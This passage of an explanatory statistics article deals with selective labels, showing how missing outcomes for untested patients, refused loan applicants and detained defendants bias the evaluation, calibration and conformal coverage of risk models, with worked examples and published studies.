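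The assumption has little effect on specificity, because almost everyone scoring below 0.1 is healthy in either case, but it has a large effect on sensitivity. Among 43,886 people, 0.1% is about 44 cases and 0.3% is about 132, a large difference next to 382 known cases. Coverage among people with tuberculosis would be just as uncertain for any prediction sets that exclude "tuberculosis" at scores below 0.1. Weighting can't resolve this uncertainty, because people with those scores have zero probability of being tested.

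*Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a review of such software, concludes that programmes that rarely test people with negative scores cannot establish that a negative score is safe. In one example, a project in the Philippines, raising the qXR threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 would have saved 42% of molecular tests instead of 25%, but increased the estimated share of missed cases from 4.4% to 10%. Most people with negative scores had no microbiological test, so the true share of missed cases is unknown. The review recommends testing everyone in a validation study, or testing a random sample of people with negative scores and weighting the results appropriately.

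Software updates also complicate monitoring. Chen and colleagues describe one product whose median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61 between versions. A programme that kept its old threshold would send more people for testing after the update, so the labelled population would change at the same time as the model.

### Evaluating a model for another hospital

Before a hospital adopts a model from elsewhere, it has no labels of its own to monitor. It has to rely on results from the original hospital, where doctors tested only some patients and the mix of patients was different. *Beyond the Training Distribution* combines corrections for both problems. For any loss, meaning a number that says how wrong a prediction is, the expected loss at the new hospital is the average over all patients at the old one of

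(1 if tested, otherwise 0) × loss × [frequency of features x at the new hospital / frequency at the old one] × 1/π(x),

where π(x) is the testing probability at the old hospital.

Suppose a second hospital has 300 patients in the low tier, 400 in the middle and 300 in the high, and the risk in each tier is the same as at the first hospital. Predicting the more likely label is wrong for 5% of patients in the low tier, 30% in the middle and 20% in the high, so the true error rate there is 19.5%. The labels come from the first hospital, which withholds 10% of its alerts.

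| Correction | Estimated error rate at the second hospital |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Selective testing only | 14.0% |
| Patient mix only | 27.7% |
| Both | 19.5% |

Correcting only for selective testing gives the correct error rate for the first hospital, but that rate is lower than the second hospital's. In this example, correcting only for the patient mix gives an estimate even further from the truth than making no correction.

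The full method is doubly robust, like the earlier methods for prediction sets. It averages predicted losses over patients at the new hospital and uses the weighted labels to correct them. Ordinary confidence intervals are valid for the estimate if researchers fit the models for the loss and the weights on separate data and the models' errors shrink fast enough. The loss can be any function of one patient's prediction and label. If it were one when a prediction set misses the true label and zero otherwise, the method would estimate one minus coverage. AUROC doesn't fit this form because it compares pairs of patients.

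The researchers tested the method on intensive care records from several US hospitals. They simulated the outcomes and the selection of labels so that they knew the true loss. When they did this, their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals with a different patient mix. The estimator that corrected only for patient mix overstated the loss, and its bias grew as selection depended more strongly on features.

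The next experiment used real laboratory results, including results for troponin I. A result existed only if a doctor had ordered the test early in the patient's stay. For some outcomes, correcting for selective testing alone gave a much lower loss than correcting for both problems. Nobody knows the results of the tests that doctors didn't order, so this experiment can show that the methods disagree but not which is right.

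The method requires overlap, labels that are missing at random, and that patients with the same features have the same risk in both hospitals. It is doubtful that labels are missing at random for the real laboratory tests, because the recorded features were only demographics, admission characteristics and the type of intensive care unit. A doctor may order a troponin test because of chest pain, which is not among them. In a separate simulation where an unrecorded variable affected both testing and outcomes, every estimator became more biased as that variable's influence grew, including the one that corrects for both problems.

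## Loan applicants whose repayment is never observed

Weighting can correct for rare testing, but not for a group that nobody tests. Lenders often create such groups. A bank that never lends below a certain credit score has no record of how people with lower scores would repay. Their testing probability is zero, so their weight is undefined.

### Calibrating on approved loans

Suppose the 1,000 people are loan applicants instead of patients, and the model predicts default instead of disease. The tiers stay the same, and the model still gives each tier its correct risk. The lender approves the 600 applicants in the low tier and refuses the other 400. It then has labels only for those 600, of whom 570 repaid (a score of 0.05) and 30 defaulted (a score of 0.95).

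At a 90% target, the rank is ceiling(601 × 0.9) = 541, so the threshold is the 541st score, 0.05. With labels for everyone, the threshold was 0.70. Every label in the middle and high tiers has a score of at least 0.20, so the prediction sets for refused applicants are empty.

| Tier | Applicants | Prediction set | True label in the set | True label in the set if it always includes the likeliest label |
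|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, approved | 600 | {repay} | 570 | 570 |
| Middle, refused | 300 | empty | 0 | 210 |
| High, refused | 100 | empty | 0 | 80 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | | 570 (57%) | 860 (86%) |

The prediction sets contain the true label for 95% of approved applicants but only 57% of all applicants. When a set is empty, the lender can at least see that something is wrong. If the lender always includes the most likely label, coverage among all applicants rises to 86%, which is still below the target, and the lender loses this warning because no set is empty.

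Separate thresholds for each class fail in another way. The 30 defaults give a threshold of 0.95 for "default", and the 570 repaid loans give 0.05 for "repay". Every refused applicant then gets the set {default}, although 230 of the 400 would have repaid. A lender that looked only at these sets would think it had been right to refuse all 400 applicants.

More loans of the same kind would not help. With a million approved applicants, the lender could estimate the low tier's 5% risk very precisely but would still know nothing about the middle tier's. The sets with the most likely label would cover 92% of everyone if the middle tier's true risk were 10%, and 77% if it were 60%, but the lender's records would be identical in both cases. Labels are missing at random here, but that isn't enough without overlap, because no labels are observed in the middle tier.

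Without overlap, weighted conformal prediction gives every refused applicant both labels. Another option is to limit the guarantee to a population with overlap. *Uncertainty Quantification for Topological Treatment Effects* (2026) gives a weighted guarantee of this kind and states that it applies to a different target population. Its weights are largest for cases that had similar chances of being treated and untreated. Under the lender's hard cut-off, no applicant had a chance of both approval and refusal, so that population is empty.

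### LendingClub's applicants in 2012

*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) assembles 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, a US online lender. Of these, 53,367 became loans with known outcomes, and 8,644 of those loans ended in default. LendingClub required a credit score of at least 660 that year. None of the 180,903 applications with a lower recorded score led to a loan, and neither did any of the 23,097 with no usable score. These two groups made up 52% of the applications.

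LendingClub made loans to 29% of the remaining applicants, but a score above 660 doesn't guarantee overlap either, because there were other requirements. Mansouri used the recorded features to estimate each applicant's chance of getting a loan, which was below 2% for 75% of all applicants. A loan to one of them would have to represent more than 50 applicants. The two groups' records also differ. A refused application shows the full amount requested, but a loan record may show less because LendingClub's credit department could reduce the amount.

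The model that looks best on issued loans may not look best on all applicants. Mansouri compared three models by their average squared error on the worst-predicted 5% of cases, where lower is better. On issued loans, a logistic regression that gave extra weight to defaults did best, with 0.66 against about 0.80 for the other two. Mansouri then estimated the same error for all applicants, using a repayment model fitted to issued loans. By this estimate, the logistic regression was worst, at 0.81, and gradient boosting (a method that combines many decision trees) was best, at 0.73. Nobody can check the second ranking, because it depends on extrapolating to applicants who never got loans. Without some assumption about how refused applicants would have repaid, a lender can at most bound the results for them.

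Calibration checks on granted loans have the same limit. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained models on LendingClub's 2013 loans and tested them on its 2016 loans. The default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. The models still ranked borrowers about as well, but their probabilities no longer matched the observed default rates. Shifting all the log-odds by one constant removed most of the mismatch. The cause can't be identified from these data, because a change in whom LendingClub approved could produce the same pattern as a weaker economy. In either case, the evidence for the recalibrated probabilities covers only people who got loans.

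### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

Reject inference means guessing the outcomes of refused applicants and adding these guesses to the training data. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reviews the usual methods. The crudest method labels every refused applicant as a defaulter. Hard cut-off augmentation scores refused applicants with a model trained on approved loans and labels those above a chosen predicted risk as defaulters. Parceling divides refused applicants into score bands and assigns defaults at random within each band, at a rate the analyst can set higher than the rate among approved applicants with similar scores.

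These guesses add no observations, so if the model trained on approved loans is wrong about refused applicants, its labels repeat the error. In *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, a model trained on approved borrowers rated 256 of 264 refused applicants as high risk and none as low risk. *AI-BAAM* presents this as evidence that the refusals were based on genuine credit risk, but none of the 264 had a loan to repay. The result shows only that the model's ratings match the earlier lending decisions, which also determined its training data.

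Some statistical methods try to correct for selection that depends on the outcome itself. They commonly rely on a shadow variable, which must predict default but not influence approval once the outcome and the other features are accounted for. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and a much larger application, and found no usable shadow variable in either. Lenders want to use every characteristic that predicts default, so any that is good enough to serve as a shadow variable will usually have influenced approval too.

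### A lender that approved some loans at random

To test whether reject inference works, researchers need to know how applicants whom the lender would normally refuse would repay. Kozodoi and colleagues had such data from Monedo, a company that made small consumer loans in Spain between 2013 and 2019. Monedo had scored and accepted 39,579 applications and refused 18,047. It had also approved 1,967 at random, without scoring them. In this random sample, 66% of borrowers fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of those accepted by score.

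Selection may not explain the whole gap. Even if all 18,047 refused applicants had defaulted, the default rate among scored applicants would have been only 58%. The files probably omit many refusals, since the approval rate in them is 69%, while Monedo's historical rates were between 20% and 40%.

The researchers trained models with several kinds of reject inference and tested them on the random sample. The last column gives the default rate among the applicants each model rated safest, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

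| Treatment of refused applicants in training | AUROC | Default rate among the safest |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| All labelled as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Hard cut-off | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Left out, approved loans weighted | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Most methods made little difference. The last row is a new method from Kozodoi and colleagues, which labels only a few of the refused applicants. It first drops the applicants least like the approved borrowers, because guesses about them are unreliable, and those most like the approved borrowers, because they add little information. A simple model then labels the cases it is most confident about, marking more as defaults than as repayments, and the procedure repeats until performance stops improving. In simulations where the researchers knew every outcome,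 this prevented about a quarter of the extra defaults caused by training on approved loans alone. Labelling every refused applicant made the training data more representative, but the harm from wrong labels often outweighed that benefit.

### Estimating performance with a prior

Selection harmed the evaluation of models more than their training. In one simulation, tests on accepted applicants predicted a default rate of 1.4% among future approvals, but the true rate was 21%. Kozodoi and colleagues propose a Bayesian evaluation that includes refused applicants.

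1. Give each refused applicant a prior probability of default. It can come from the score that led to the refusal or from an earlier model.
2. Draw a random label for each refused applicant from that probability.
3. Compute the performance measure on the accepted applicants with their real labels and the refused ones with their random labels.
4. Repeat the draws and average the results until the average settles.

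The method needs a default probability for every refused applicant, and its estimate can be only as good as those probabilities. If the example lender uses the sets that always include the most likely label, correct priors of 30% and 80% give the correct coverage among all applicants, 86%. If the prior for the middle tier were 15% instead, the evaluation would give (570 + 255 + 80)/1,000 = 90.5%, and the lender would wrongly believe it had met its 90% target. Coverage is a simple average, so repeated draws only reproduce the priors. They are more useful for a measure such as AUROC, which compares pairs of applicants.

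At Monedo, the priors were good enough to improve the estimates a great deal. The table gives each estimate's typical error (root mean squared error), measured against performance on the random sample.

| Evaluation method | Error in AUROC | Error in default rate among the safest |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted applicants only | 0.123 | 3.6 points |
| Accepted applicants, weighted | 0.128 | 3.2 points |
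| Doubly robust | not applicable | 11.7 points |
| Bayesian | 0.011 | 1.3 points |

Weighting barely helped, and Kozodoi and colleagues note that it can't represent kinds of applicant found only among those refused. They attribute the poor doubly robust result to the difficulty of predicting a model's errors from 2,409 features, and to changes they had to make because no refused applicant had an observed outcome. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so its old scores probably reflected most of what determined who was approved. In simulations, Bayesian evaluation still beat evaluation on accepted applicants when the researchers added heavy noise to the priors or shifted them all up or down.

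The researchers simulated loans averaging $375 at 17.33% interest. If the lender loses half of what a defaulter owes, their reject inference method adds $2.97 of profit per loan. Using Bayesian evaluation to decide what share of applicants to approve adds $29.27, which they describe as a profit improvement of about 8%. These are simulated profits, not Monedo's actual earnings. They also put the gain from better evaluation at no more than 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on a $375 loan, which doesn't quite match the $29.27. On either figure, better evaluation adds several times as much profit as reject inference.

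### When retraining doesn't correct a mistake

A prior taken from old scores is least reliable for a group that the old model misjudged. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) studies how such a misjudgement can last. It calls a group censored if every successive model rejects it, so that the lender never sees an outcome from it. The lender fits a model, approves the applicants it rates highly enough, adds their outcomes to the data and fits the next model. If the first model wrongly predicts that a group will default, the lender rejects the group and gets no repayment data from it that could correct the error.

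The first mistake can arise because the original data lack good borrowers from the group, or because the group's features change after training. Temporarily tightening the approval rule can also exclude a group from the data permanently. Label errors can have the same effect. In one of the paper's examples, 70% of a group have the good outcome, but the records wrongly mark 40% of those people as bad. Only 42% of the group then appear good, so a model that requires at least 50% rejects the whole group.

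Refusal also prevents people without a credit history from building one. Chien and colleagues cite an estimate of about 26 million such consumers in the United States, though it comes from a 2015 report.

Retraining can even make the error as large as the model allows. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a population in which everyone repays. One feature is −1 for 90% of applicants and +1 for the rest. The model has a single parameter θ, which can't be negative, and gives an applicant with feature x a repayment probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θx)). If the lender saw everyone's outcomes, the best choice would be θ = 0, which gives each applicant 50%. But if the lender starts with any positive θ and approves only applicants with a probability of at least 50%, it sees outcomes only for those with x = +1. They all repay, so retraining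 raises θ to its maximum. If the maximum is 3, the model gives the other 90% of applicants a 5% chance of repaying, although all of them would repay. The example is artificial because the model is so restricted, but it doesn't require applicants to change their behavior.

Ordinary performance measures don't reveal the problem. Chien and colleagues simulated a lender that retrained over 12 periods, starting with data that excluded all good borrowers from the censored group, which made up 15% of applicants. In their main setup, this lender approved nobody from the group, while a lender that started with unbiased data approved 59% of it.

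| Lender | AUROC among approved applicants | AUROC among everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with biased data | 0.795 | 0.671 |
| Starts with unbiased data | 0.779 | 0.777 |

A monitoring team that could see only the first column would prefer the biased lender. Several calibration measures also differed little between approved applicants and all applicants. Coverage among approved applicants doesn't reveal the bias either, because it excludes the missing group.

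### Recourse and random approval

Chien and colleagues tested two ways to bring censored groups back into the data. With recourse, the lender tells refused applicants what they could change to get approved, such as increasing their savings. With random exploration, the lender approves 1% of the applicants the model would refuse, choosing either uniformly or by favoring those the model rates lowest. The table shows the share of the censored group's applications that the lender approved in three of the eight simulated settings.

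| Remedy | Group repays more often than average | Group membership doesn't affect repayment | Most complex setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Random, uniform | 14.6% | 12.3% | 27.1% |
| Random, favouring the lowest-rated | 21.3% | 1.2% | 22.6% |
| Recourse | 41.6% | 47.3% | 8.4% |
| Recourse and uniform random approval | 53.0% | 51.2% | 15.7% |
| No censoring to begin with | 58.6% | 33.5% | 48.7% |

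In the paper's results, favouring the lowest-rated applicants brought in more of the censored group in five of the eight settings, not in all eight as stated in its text. This approach helps when the model is badly wrong about the group. If the group is close to the approval threshold, the random approvals go to other people.

Recourse did best where the suggested changes also made people more likely to repay. The changes reduced bad outcomes by 22% in the first setting but made them more common in the most complex one. The simulations assume that every refused applicant follows the advice. Recourse fails altogether if no realistic change is large enough. When the researchers narrowed the range of one changeable feature, the group remained excluded.

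For coverage guarantees, recourse has a further limit. An applicant who raises their savings and then gets a loan provides an outcome for someone with higher savings, so the lender still has no outcomes for people with the original features. Random approval does restore overlap, as withholding alerts at random did at the hospital. (The loan itself may affect whether someone keeps up with their payments, which is a separate problem.)

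Random approval is slow for small groups. If a lender refuses 100 people per period, approves 1% of them at random, and the censored group makes up 1% of the refusals, the lender will wait an average of 100 periods for one outcome from that group. Random approval is also riskier for an applicant than an extra blood test is for a patient, because a borrower who defaults ends up with a worse credit record. Chien and colleagues point out that favouring the lowest-rated applicants puts more of this risk on the people predicted to be least likely to repay.

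## Testing and bail decisions based on information the model lacks

An automated lender has a record of why it refused someone, but doctors and judges also act on what they see and hear, much of which is never recorded. Weighting can then give the wrong answer even when every kind of case in the data has some chance of being tested.

### Symptoms that the records omit

Suppose the hospital again tests everyone in the middle and high tiers, along with 60 of the 600 patients in the low tier. This time doctors choose the 60 by their symptoms, which nobody records, and 20 of them are sick. A random 60 would have included three sick patients on average.

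The records still show that the hospital tested one low-tier patient in ten, so weighting counts each of the 60 as ten.

| | Tested | Untested | Everyone, by weighting | Everyone, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients in the low tier | 20 of 60 | 10 of 540 | 200 of 600 | 30 of 600 |
| Coverage at threshold 0.70 | 91% | 98% | 78% | 95% |

The hospital would conclude that its sets fall far short of a 90% target and would recompute the threshold with the same weights. Scores up to 0.80 carry only 800 of the 1,000 units of weight, so the threshold would rise to 0.95 and every patient would get both labels, making the sets useless. Without weights, the threshold would have stayed at 0.70, which covers 95% of all patients, so there was no shortfall to fix. Testing more patients in the same way would only make the hospital more confident in the incorrect 78% figure.

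Doctors tested 20 of the 30 sick patients in the tier and 40 of the 570 healthy ones, so the correct weights are 1.5 for each tested sick patient and 14.25 for each tested healthy one. But the hospital can't calculate these weights without knowing how many of the untested patients are sick.

The error is in the opposite direction if the tested patients are healthier than untested ones with the same records, perhaps because the sickest can't travel to the clinic. If only one of the 60 were sick, weighting would estimate coverage among the sick at 94%, when it is really 85%. Bail decisions also select in this direction, because judges release people who seem safe. Released defendants are therefore likely to behave better than detained defendants with the same file would have if released.

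Some developers avoid weighting and record untested patients as healthy. In this example that gives a total of 190 sick patients, close to the true 200. It would have given only 173 if testing in the low tier had been random, so its accuracy depends on how good doctors are at finding the sick. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies the harm this does when doctors test one group less than another. A model trained on such labels can give a group low risk estimates just because its members are tested less. The paper's method replaces each assumed "healthy" label with the model's current risk estimate, refits the model and repeats. This narrowed the gap in performance between groups in simulations and in a sepsis task based on real clinical data. However, the method assumes that labels are missing at random, which isn't true when doctors act on unrecorded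 symptoms.

### Heart disease that doesn't show on the electrocardiogram

Hidden information can bias an estimate of coverage and, worse, make a model rank patients backwards. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* explains how this happens, using the example of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart muscle. Some forms leave a clear mark on an electrocardiogram, but others may leave none. Confirming the syndrome requires an invasive catheter examination of the arteries, which doctors order for few patients.

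We can split the disease into a visible form and an invisible one. Let π be the share of all patients who have the invisible form, whatever their trace looks like. For patients with trace x, let a(x) be the chance that they are tested if they have the invisible form, and b(x) the chance if they don't. Bayes' rule then gives the odds of invisible disease among tested and untested patients.

odds among the tested = π/(1 − π) × a(x)/b(x)

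odds among the untested = π/(1 − π) × (1 − a(x))/(1 − b(x))

A patient with an alarming trace will probably get the test whatever their other symptoms, so a(x) and b(x) are close. A patient with a normal trace gets it only if something else worries the doctor, such as severe chest pain, so a(x) is much larger than b(x). As a result, invisible disease is associated with normal traces among tested patients, although the two are unrelated in the population.

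Whether this reverses the ranking depends on its size. If the two forms never occur together, a normal trace looks more dangerous than an abnormal one among the tested when

extra invisible disease with the normal trace > extra visible disease with the abnormal trace.

The study's simulation reduces each trace to a number from 0 (most normal) to 1 (most abnormal). In one version, 70% of the disease is invisible. A symptom that is not among the model's inputs occurs in 90% of patients with invisible disease and 10% of other patients. Doctors test 90% of patients with the symptom. For patients without the symptom, the chance of a test rises from 5% for the most normal trace to 90% for the most abnormal. These settings imply the following risks of disease.

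| | Most normal trace | Most abnormal trace |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 35% | 56% |
| Tested | 75% | 56% |
| Untested | 14% | 56% |

A model that learned the tested patients' risks perfectly would rate the normal trace as the more dangerous one. A prediction set containing only "disease" would cover 75% of the tested patients with a normal trace and 14% of the untested ones.

Across all untested patients in this simulation, the model's AUROC was 0.38, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The researchers also varied how strongly testing depended on the trace and the symptom. With 70% of the disease invisible, the model's ranking became worse than guessing when this dependence reached about 60% of full strength. At full strength, the ranking became worse than guessing once invisible disease made up roughly 35–40% of cases.

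Weights based on the trace alone left the AUROC unchanged at 0.378. Weights that also used the hidden symptom raised it to 0.638, even though the model's only input was still the trace. Training on visible disease alone, without weights, did the same. But that approach requires labels that distinguish visible from invisible disease, and its probabilities were less accurate for the disease as a whole because they left out the invisible cases.

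### What happened with real electrocardiograms

The researchers then looked for this reversal in emergency department records from an urban academic hospital. In 2,437 visits, the patient had a catheter examination within ten days. In another 65,854, the patient had neither that examination nor a stress test. The researchers further trained three existing neural networks for electrocardiograms on the first group to predict who would get a stent or bypass operation within ten days. They counted either procedure as confirmed disease.

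Untested patients have no such label. The researchers instead checked whether the scores predicted a major cardiac event within 30 days, or death.

| Model | Stent or bypass, catheterised | Cardiac event, untested | Death, untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-MEM | 0.770 | 0.478 | 0.442 |
| ECGFounder | 0.745 | 0.422 | 0.396 |
| ECGFlow | 0.740 | 0.381 | 0.387 |

All the figures are AUROCs. The models were useful among catheterised patients, but untested people with higher scores tended to have fewer events and deaths.

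Later events are only a proxy for missed disease, because not every missed case leads to an event and events can have other causes. Events followed 12.7% of the untested visits, and many of those may reflect other serious illness. The outcome and the group of patients also differ between the first column and the others, so the table can't show how much of the fall comes from selective testing.

A second experiment varied the training target. It used electrocardiograms from patients in Chongqing, all of whom had undergone the catheter examination and received a detailed diagnosis. The researchers trained a separate model for each diagnosis and applied each one unchanged to the emergency department patients.

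| Training target | AUROC for that target, Chongqing | AUROC for cardiac events, catheterised | AUROC for cardiac events, untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack with a raised ST segment | 0.908 | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack from a blocked artery | 0.866 | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack without a raised ST segment | 0.737 | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.648 | 0.573 | 0.517 |
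| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.402 | 0.310 |

A rise in the ST segment, a part of the ECG trace, is the defining sign of the first kind of heart attack. Unstable angina may leave the trace normal. Among untested patients, the event rate rose with the blocked-artery score, from 2.7% in the lowest tenth of scores to 30.5% in the highest. It fell as the unstable-angina score rose, from 34.3% in the lowest tenth to 5.7% in the highest. The model for any acute coronary syndrome mixed the two patterns, with high event rates at both ends of its scale, and was barely better than guessing.

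This contrast fits the theory but may have another explanation. The unstable angina model also ranked catheterised patients backwards (0.402). Some of the Chongqing patients without unstable angina had heart attacks, so the model may partly have learned to tell milder disease from heart attacks. If so, higher scores would predict fewer cardiac events in any group, tested or not.

The researchers recommend choosing targets that the model's inputs can reveal, or adding symptoms and blood results to the inputs. If the target is narrower, any coverage guarantee applies only to that narrower target, so a prediction set for blocked arteries can be correct for a patient whose unstable angina goes unnoticed.

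### Bail and the leniency of judges

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "selective labels" in a study of bail. Comparing a model with judges seems to require the outcomes of people the judges detained, which the court never observes.

Their method, contraction, avoids this by using differences in leniency between judges. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and two judges get 1,000 defendants each. The lenient judge detains 100, and 135 of the other 900 miss their court date. The strict judge detains 300, and 90 of the other 700 miss theirs. To see whether a model could choose better, a researcher takes the 900 people the lenient judge released and removes the 200 the model rates as riskiest. That leaves 700, the same number as the strict judge released. If only 58 of them missed court, compared with the strict judge's 90, the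 model chose the extra detentions better than the strict judge did.

The rule under evaluation detains the 100 people the lenient judge detained and 200 more whom the model picks. The court observed every outcome used in this comparison, so there is no need to guess how a detained person would have behaved. What the lenient judge knew doesn't matter, because the rule includes that judge's decisions.

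Contraction also can't measure how the model would do on its own, since the model might release some of the 100. It can't evaluate any rule that releases more than 90% of defendants either. Defendants must be randomly assigned to judges, because otherwise the lenient judge may get safer defendants. The method also needs a lenient judge with many cases, and defendants must behave the same way after release whichever judge released them.

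Economists also use differences in judges' leniency to estimate the effects of detention itself, but that requires a further condition called average monotonicity. Roughly, each defendant's chance of detention must tend to rise with the judge's overall strictness. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* analyses how judges who interpret evidence differently can violate this condition. It may also fail if a judge is lenient overall but strict with certain kinds of defendant. Contraction doesn't need the condition when it compares total failures at equal release rates.

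The best-known application is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), which covers 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The researchers trained a model on released defendants to predict failure to appear in court, the only risk that New York judges were supposed to consider. Among the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, judges had released 48.5%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

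Kleinberg and colleagues then compared lenient judges with stricter ones. If the stricter judges had chosen their additional detentions by predicted risk, they could have prevented the same number of failures to appear with 48.2% as many additional detentions. In a second simulation, the model decided every case. The model could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or cut detention by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear.

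The figures from the second simulation are better known but depend on a stronger assumption. A model that decides every case will release some people whom the judges detained, and the simulation has to estimate their outcomes from those of released defendants with similar files. If the judges had good reasons for detaining these defendants that weren't in the file, the defendants' outcomes would have been worse than the simulation assumes. The comparison between lenient and strict judges doesn't have this weakness.

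### A randomised trial in Dane County

A trial can randomise the advice that judges receive, even where the law requires a judge to decide. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses such a trial from Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges there choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the arrested person without a deposit. A formula recommends one or the other using the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history. The judge saw the score and the recommendation in a random half of cases.

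The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests. Judges chose a signature bond in 705 of the 943 cases without the recommendation and in 705 of the 948 cases with it. Their decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and in 69.9% when they did not.

Ben-Michael and colleagues define a correct decision by what the person would do if released on a signature bond. Cash bail is a false positive if the person would have attended court and not been arrested again. A signature bond is a false negative if the person then misses court or is arrested again. The court can count false negatives but not false positives, because it never sees what people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

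The trial can still measure how the advice changes the number of false positives. Suppose N of every 100 people would stay out of trouble. Randomisation makes N the same on average with and without the advice. If judges give signature bonds to 60 of those N people without the advice and to 62 with it, the number of false positives falls from N − 60 to N − 62, so the advice prevents two false positives whatever N is.

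For this argument to hold, the advice must affect people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. This condition could fail if a judge told people their scores. Seeing a recommendation in one case must also not influence the judge's decisions in later ones, which is why the analysis is limited to first arrests.

The researchers found no significant effect on false positives, false negatives or their total, whether the outcome was missing court, new criminal activity or new violent criminal activity. The estimates were fairly precise. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews criminal justice tools more broadly and likewise concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

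The trial had no group in which the score alone decided bail, so it can only give a range for how the score would compare with judges. When judges did not have the advice, they disagreed with the formula in 284 cases. In 195 of these, the formula recommended cash bail but the judge gave a signature bond, so the court saw how the person behaved. In the other 89, the judge set cash bail when the formula recommended a signature bond, so the outcome under a signature bond is unknown. The range has to allow for every possible outcome in such cases.

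The range was still narrow enough to be informative. Following the formula in every case would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail, and to more errors overall in predicting violent crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues also examined how the result depends on how bad one error is relative to the other. For missing court, judges alone were preferable if an unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. For violent crime, they were preferable if an unnecessary cash bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent crime. The data did not support preferring the formula at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

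These results don't contradict those from New York. The Dane County formula is a simple scoring rule that recommended cash bail more often than judges set it, whereas the New York comparisons set a machine-learning model's number of detentions equal to the judges'. The Dane County figures are also interim, covering about 40% of the cases in the trial, and some people given cash bail pay it and are released.

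Withholding a hospital's alerts at random produces new labels, so it is much more useful for estimating coverage than randomising advice to judges. When the Dane County trial withheld the score, the judge still made the bail decision, and the outcome was still unobserved for everyone given cash bail. The trial can therefore measure a change in error rates, but not the share of all arrested people a prediction set would cover.

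### Known prevalence and expert judgement

Outside knowledge can replace some of the missing labels. Suppose the example hospital knows from a national survey that 20% of its patients have the disease, or 200 of the 1,000. Its tests have found 20 + 90 + 80 = 190 of them, so ten of the 540 untested patients must be sick. All 540 have the set {healthy}, which is wrong for those ten. Including these ten errors gives the correct coverage, 95%, without any assumption about how doctors chose whom to test.

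The answer is only as accurate as the survey. If the hospital believed the prevalence was 22%, it would infer 30 sick patients among the untested and coverage of 93%. Prevalence also gives only the total number of sick patients, so if the hospital had left patients untested in the middle tier too, it wouldn't know how to divide the remaining sick patients between the tiers.

*Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2023) combines known prevalence with a model of how doctors decide whom to test. Each person's risk score r is the sum of a part predicted from recorded features X and a hidden part Z.

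r = β·X + Z

chance of disease = sigmoid(r)

chance of a test = sigmoid(αr + δ·X)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. The doctor responds to all of r, including the part that isn't in the records, and α measures how strongly. The coefficients δ capture reasons for testing other than risk, such as an age-based screening policy or unequal access to care.

Many combinations of these parameters can fit the same records, so Balachandar and colleagues add two constraints. The prevalence constraint fixes the average risk in the whole population. The expertise constraint sets δ to zero for some features because they should affect testing only through risk. For example, two people with the same cancer risk should be equally likely to be tested, whatever their height.

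A proof for a simplified version of the model shows that fixing one parameter at a value drawn from its estimated distribution does not on average increase the uncertainty about the others, and usually reduces it. In 200 simulated datasets, each constraint made nearly all the estimates more precise and more accurate. The data came from the model itself and the constraints were true, so these results don't show what a false constraint would do.

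The test on real data used records from 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Over ten years, 51% of them had a mammogram, and 3% of those tested were diagnosed with breast cancer. Balachandar and colleagues set the overall prevalence at 2%. These rounded figures imply a rate of about 1% among untested women, a third of the rate among tested women.

Without the prevalence constraint, the model's inferred risk of breast cancer first rose and then fell with age, which contradicts medical evidence. Routine screening in the UK starts at 50, so younger women who get mammograms often have a particular reason, and the youngest women tested are unusually high-risk. With the constraint, the inferred risk rose with age.

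The researchers also checked the model against information it hadn't used.

| Check | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer among tested women, by predicted risk | 1.8% | 6.0% |
| Later cancer among untested women who returned for a follow-up, by predicted risk | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Family history of breast cancer, by inferred hidden risk | 7.5% | 15.6% |

The second row gives rare evidence about untested people, but only some of them returned, and those who did may differ from the rest. The third row suggests that the hidden part of the score reflects real risk, since the model had no data on family history. According to the model, women at high genetic risk also had fewer mammograms than their overall risk would warrant, perhaps because their doctors had no genetic results.

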